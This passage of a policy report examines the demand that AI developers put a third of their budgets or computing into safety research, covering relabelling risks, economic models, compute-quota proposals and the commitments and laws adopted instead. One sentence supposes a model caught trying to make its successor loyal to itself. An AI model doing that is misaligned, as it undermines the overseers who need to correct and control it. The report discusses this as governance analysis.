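The pledge also illustrates the most obvious objection to the one-third demand, which is that a developer can meet it by labeling more of its work as safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named a version of this problem in *Safetywashing*. They compared language models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general ability, and found that on many of the safety tests the two rose together. A company could therefore count the cost of building a more capable model as safety research because the model scored higher on those safety tests.

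They proposed concentrating on safety measures that don't simply follow general ability. A similar approach would help with spending. A developer could publish its safety share under both a narrow and a wide definition and list the mixed projects separately, so readers could see if growth came only from the mixed category. A determined company could still relabel projects, but the relabelling would be visible provided someone could inspect them.

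A deeper difficulty is that safety and capabilities work do partly overlap. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this "safety-capability entanglement" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Some important safety measures also advance capabilities, and others require advanced capabilities. OpenAI describes the necessary safety work as "tightly integrated with model building and deployment". That may be true, but it is also a convenient view for a developer, because it makes safety work almost impossible to count separately.

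Whether research that improves both safety and capability should count toward the third depends on what the third is for. At Ditchley, the scientists said the aim was to learn how to make systems safe. Excluding every method that also improves the product would leave out research useful for that aim, so the extra-cost rule suits their demand better than a ban on mixed projects would. The narrow definition would be necessary if the aim were to slow the development of more capable systems, because mixed work contributes to that development.

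### Could the field use the money?

A third of the hypothetical developer's budget is $3 billion. Divided among the 373 safety staff Olson counted at four companies, that would be about $8 million per person each year, more than any company could sensibly spend on salaries. If the developer keeps its total budget fixed and doubles its alignment spending every year, it needs a little over three years to get from 3.3 percent to a third. A much shorter deadline would encourage waste or the relabelling of other work as safety.

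The main reply is that safety work can use a lot of computing even with a small staff. The Superalignment team had about 25 people left when it closed, and one of Kahn's sources said a lack of computing had held back its more ambitious ideas. Its central plan was to build an automated alignment researcher, a system that would use vast amounts of computing to do the research itself. Monitoring can also use a great deal of computing without many extra people.

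The objection is stronger against the demand on governments. The Paris Peace Forum consulted researchers and funders in ten countries about research on AI and cyberattacks, and concluded that the way money is allocated limited the work more than any shortage of it. Researchers outside the companies depend on developers for access to the best models. People who know both machine learning and security are rare, and well-resourced laboratories attract them with higher pay. One American funder said that getting from a call for proposals to payment takes about five months even in the best case. Tripling the grants wouldn't solve these problems, though some of the money could go towards computing and better salaries.

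### What economics can add

The public-good argument explains why developers would spend too little on safety, but getting from there to a number is much harder.

The best-known attempt is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. He starts from what people already pay to avoid smaller dangers. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 percent chance of death worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones then models how far spending could reduce the risk, and finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified even if one gives no weight to future generations.

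One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion, more than the $285.9 billion that Stanford HAI estimates for all private AI investment in the United States in 2025. So Jones's result, if one accepts its assumptions about risk, supports spending far more on safety than developers could plausibly be spending now. It doesn't support one third in particular, because it concerns a share of national income, not of a company's R&D budget.

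A simple model shows when one third is the right share. Suppose a developer divides its R&D budget between safety, S, and everything else, C, and the value of the result to society is V = CᵃSᵇ. Here *a* is the percentage gain in value from spending 1 percent more on other R&D, and *b* is the percentage gain from spending 1 percent more on safety. The best division equalises the return on the last dollar of each, so aV/C = bV/S. Safety's share of the budget is then b/(a + b), which is one third when *b* is half of *a*.

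The formula is crude, since it treats a system with no safety spending as worthless rather than dangerous, but it shows how much the best share depends on *b*, for which there is no good estimate. The best share would be 20 percent if safety spending were a quarter as productive as other R&D, and 50 percent if it were equally productive. One third is a reasonable guess within that range, but the economics gives no reason to prefer it to nearby shares.

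## Who took up the figure and what governments chose instead

Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of *Managing AI Risks*, has probably done more than anyone else to keep the one-third figure in public view, but he asks for a share of companies' computing power rather than their money. In June 2024 he said companies should use 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources to study how AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). By April 2025 he wanted "like a third" of their computing power, CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* reports.

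Geoffrey Hinton doubts that companies will spend far more on safety research unless governments make them. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview on the Nobel Prize website, he argues that governments can force big companies to do so. After winning the 2024 physics prize, he also said that governments should make large companies supply the computing that young safety researchers need, according to the University of Toronto's *In his words*. The Ditchley signatories, by contrast, asked developers only for a commitment. Bengio and Russell backed the one-third figure in the Ditchley and Beijing statements and in *Managing AI Risks*, each time as a request.

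Ya-Qin Zhang also asked for a share of spending, but much less than one third. On 24 March 2024, two weeks after the Beijing meeting, he told the China Development Forum that AI developers should spend 10 percent of their funds on studying risk, Yicai Global reported. He may have chosen a number that companies could accept, or simply thought 10 percent was right.

CBS News asked the AI labs in its report how much of their computing went to safety, and none gave a number. Anthropic has since estimated, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI R&D computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This self-reported figure covers one week and measures computing rather than money. Even so, Anthropic, which has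 the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, would need to multiply its safety computing by more than five to reach a third of the same total.

### A proposal for a legal minimum

The clearest plan to make a fixed share compulsory comes from the AI Futures Project, a think tank that forecasts AI development. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the group published in August 2026, proposed that the American government require frontier developers to use, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. Developers could also donate the safety computing to non-profits. The proposal is not a bill, and the group calls its ideas tentative and spent less than a week on them.

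Its most useful idea is a way to handle relabelling. Auditors would check that the company had published the results and, with some exceptions, the code, so they would not have to decide whether an experiment was really about safety. A company that used these chips to build a stronger model would pay for the work and hand the benefits to its competitors. The drawback is that a company might keep its best production code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real systems. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough that little would go wrong if the company spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the minimum once the rules worked.

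Twenty-five percent is much stricter than a third, despite being the smaller number, because it is a share of *all* computing, including the chips that answer customers' questions. How much stricter depends on how a developer already divides its computing. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models this choice from a starting point of 45 percent for customers, 5 percent for safety research and 50 percent for capability research. These numbers are a scenario, not data from a company.

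| Allocation | Customers | Safety | Capability | Safety as a share of R&D computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 45% | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| A third of R&D, taken from capability research | 45% | 18.3% | 36.7% | 33% |
| A third of R&D, taken from customers | 25% | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| A third of all computing, taken from capability research | 45% | 33.3% | 21.7% | 61% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 70% | 25% | 5% | 83% |

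Hinton has not said clearly whether he means a third of all computing or a third of research computing. For this hypothetical developer, the first would require nearly twice as much safety work as the second.

### How much would a third slow things down?

In Gan's model, the speed of capability research grows with the square root of its computing power, so halving the computing power cuts the speed to about 71 percent of what it was. At the starting allocation, a developer takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything.

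If the developer reaches a third of R&D by cutting capability research from 50 to 36.7 percent, research runs at about 86 percent of its former speed. Under Gan's equations, the period then ends at about 19.8 months, a delay of less than two months, while safety research gets 3.7 times as much computing. If customers give up the computing instead, safety research gets five times as much and there is no delay. So on these assumptions the one-third demand would greatly expand safety research and barely slow capabilities.

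Gan also asks whether the computing should come from customers or capability research. If research chips can switch to serving customers as soon as the period ends, finishing early is valuable and customers should give up the computing. If they can't, delay does little harm and capability research should contribute. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and concludes that for such a company taking computing from capability research is the smaller sacrifice in either case. These results rest on judgements about risk that nobody can check yet, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

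### What governments and companies adopted

On 2 November 2023, two days after the Ditchley statement was released, leaders and AI companies at Bletchley Park agreed on the session outcomes in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Governments planned to invest in public capacity for testing and safety research, "depending on their circumstances", but did not specify an amount or share. Developers accepted responsibility for devising and carrying out safety tests. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do some of this work itself.

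At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks that define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. On funding, they promised only "sufficient resources" and gave no number. The signatories included Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had endorsed the one-third figure in Beijing two months earlier.

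Chinese companies made similar promises at home. Twenty-two of them had signed voluntary AI safety commitments by July 2025, when the organisers released an updated version called the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Signatories agree to have safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about their models. Concordia AI's summary mentions no minimum size for the teams. The update broadened the 2024 commitment to advance frontier safety research to include preventing risks and assessing misuse, which if anything moved it further from a research budget. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the same Shanghai conference, calls for more R&D investment in interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings), transparency and safety. Concordia AI reports no spending figure for the plan and no government body assigned to carry it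 out.

American states have chosen to require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under these laws, the public would learn much more about a developer's tests and accidents than about its budget.

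The most recent proposals have the same emphasis. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out five principles for American legislation, none of which is a minimum for safety spending. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier.

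### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law

In 2024, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a "45-degree law", which resembles a quota but is not one. It holds that safety should advance in proportion to capability, like a diagonal line on a chart of the two. Concordia AI reports that an official of China's economic planning agency praised it in July 2025 as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety.

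The law concerns progress and sets no budget. Equal progress would require equal spending only if safety and capability cost the same to improve. If one step up in safety costs *p* and one step up in capability costs *q*, a developer that takes both steps spends p/(p + q) of the total on safety. That share is one third only if the safety step costs half as much as the capability step, and it would be two thirds if the safety step cost twice as much.

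No one has a common scale for comparing progress in safety with progress in capability. Zhou's laboratory and Concordia AI have made a more modest start with a published risk framework that sets warning indicators and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks and self-replication. A follow-up report tested 18 leading models against these indicators and red lines. Such tests can show that a model has become too dangerous for its safeguards, but not whether safety in general has kept up with capability.

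Anthropic recently acted on a similar principle. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The length of such a pause depends on the progress of the safety work rather than its cost.

### Quotas and requirements on results

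The best argument for a quota is that it can start before anyone knows how to prove a system safe. Gan's model gives this some support. In the model, a regulator who fixes a constant share before learning how well safety research works loses little compared with one who knows in advance, provided that safety work does not also advance capability. But much real safety work does advance capability, which makes a fixed share harder to set because the regulator doesn't know how much capability each unit of safety work will add.

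A common quota also limits the competitive penalty. Hinton told BNN Bloomberg that companies might not object "if all of them had to do it". The arithmetic mostly supports this. If two developers with fixed R&D budgets both raise their safety share from 5 percent to a third, each cuts its other R&D by the same proportion, and the richer one stays ahead by the same ratio. But a developer that already spends a third cuts nothing, so those that have neglected safety must cut the most. That seems fair, though they are also the ones who would lobby against the quota. A quota in one country does nothing to equalise costs with developers elsewhere.

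The AI Futures Project adds two less obvious advantages of a minimum percentage. A government would find it harder to use one to punish a company it disliked, because the same number applies to every company and cheating is easier to prove than a biased judgement about risk. A minimum percentage can also fund research that will matter in several years, which a rule about current risk may not encourage.

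Despite this, the group prefers a well-run limit on risk. It points out that a constant share of computing adds most of its extra time while systems are still fairly weak, when that time is worth less. A limit on risk also rewards specific precautions. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the useful response is to withdraw the model, not to start another research project. A company under a risk limit would have a reason to choose a safer but less efficient design, whereas under a quota it would gain nothing by doing so unless the cost counted as safety spending.

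But a requirement on results depends on accurate measurement. As an example, the group suggests capping existential risk at around 1 percent per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk each company creates. No assessor has shown that they can make such estimates reliably. The group cites an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR as an existing example of outside assessment, but it contains no quantitative risk estimates. Companies would also press assessors for lower numbers. If the estimates are poor, a developer could satisfy the rule with a persuasive document, much as it could satisfy a quota with generous accounting.

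Several recent proposals try to get around this choice:

- A trigger. The think tank IFP wants incentives to move resources towards safety or wider use of AI only after automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. A pseudonymous forum writer, ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asks companies to commit a quarter of their computing to safety by the time models reach 205 on an index of general capability, where GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The writer bases the quarter on the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety. HongJiang Zhang's figure for nuclear equipment makers was 95 percent of R&D costs, so the comparison with nuclear power can justify almost any number.
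- A ceiling on capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast self-improvement by AI, by about a year. They count work that advances both safety and capability as capability work. That reverses the incentive under the one-third demand, where a developer gains by calling mixed work safety.
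- Disclosure first. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report regularly how they divide their computing, and outside auditors to verify the reports.

Disclosure is the most promising of these as a next step, because a quota, a ceiling and many kinds of safety requirement would all depend on it. Larsen and Dean describe how a company could log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and publish the totals for an auditor to check. This would largely settle who does the checking, which the Ditchley signatories left open, though it would cover only computing and not salaries.

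A quota can also be combined with a requirement on results, as in the Ditchley and Beijing statements, but even together they may not slow development enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that investment in preventing risks is no longer sufficient, and that capability progress must slow so that prevention can catch up. If this is right, spending a third of a rapidly growing budget on safety could fund a lot of research but still leave too little time to use it.

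### Have governments used the statements?

At the Venice meeting of IDAIS, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a reference when making policies and regulations. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' announcement that quotes him, names no policy as an example. Zhang is well placed to know what Chinese officials read, but as a convenor he also has an interest in the series looking influential.

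The claim that IDAIS influenced legislators is plausible for some of the group's other requests. Its members have asked for independent audits and incident reporting, which Illinois and New York now require. But many other people wanted the same things, so the resemblance doesn't show that legislators got the ideas from IDAIS.

In China, personal contact may matter more than the texts. Around the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, Hinton and Andrew Yao met the city's Communist Party secretary, a member of the national Politburo, and Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI notes that the official accounts do not reveal which AI safety risks they discussed. Chinese experts also have their own institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls it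 pivotal for the country's frontier AI governance. A government official has confirmed that the association's founders had state support.

That association hosted the session where the updated Chinese commitments were released. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue Lan, who had all supported the one-third figure in earlier joint texts, took part. The session would have been a natural place for any influence the group had on spending to appear, but Concordia AI's account of the seven commitments includes no spending share.
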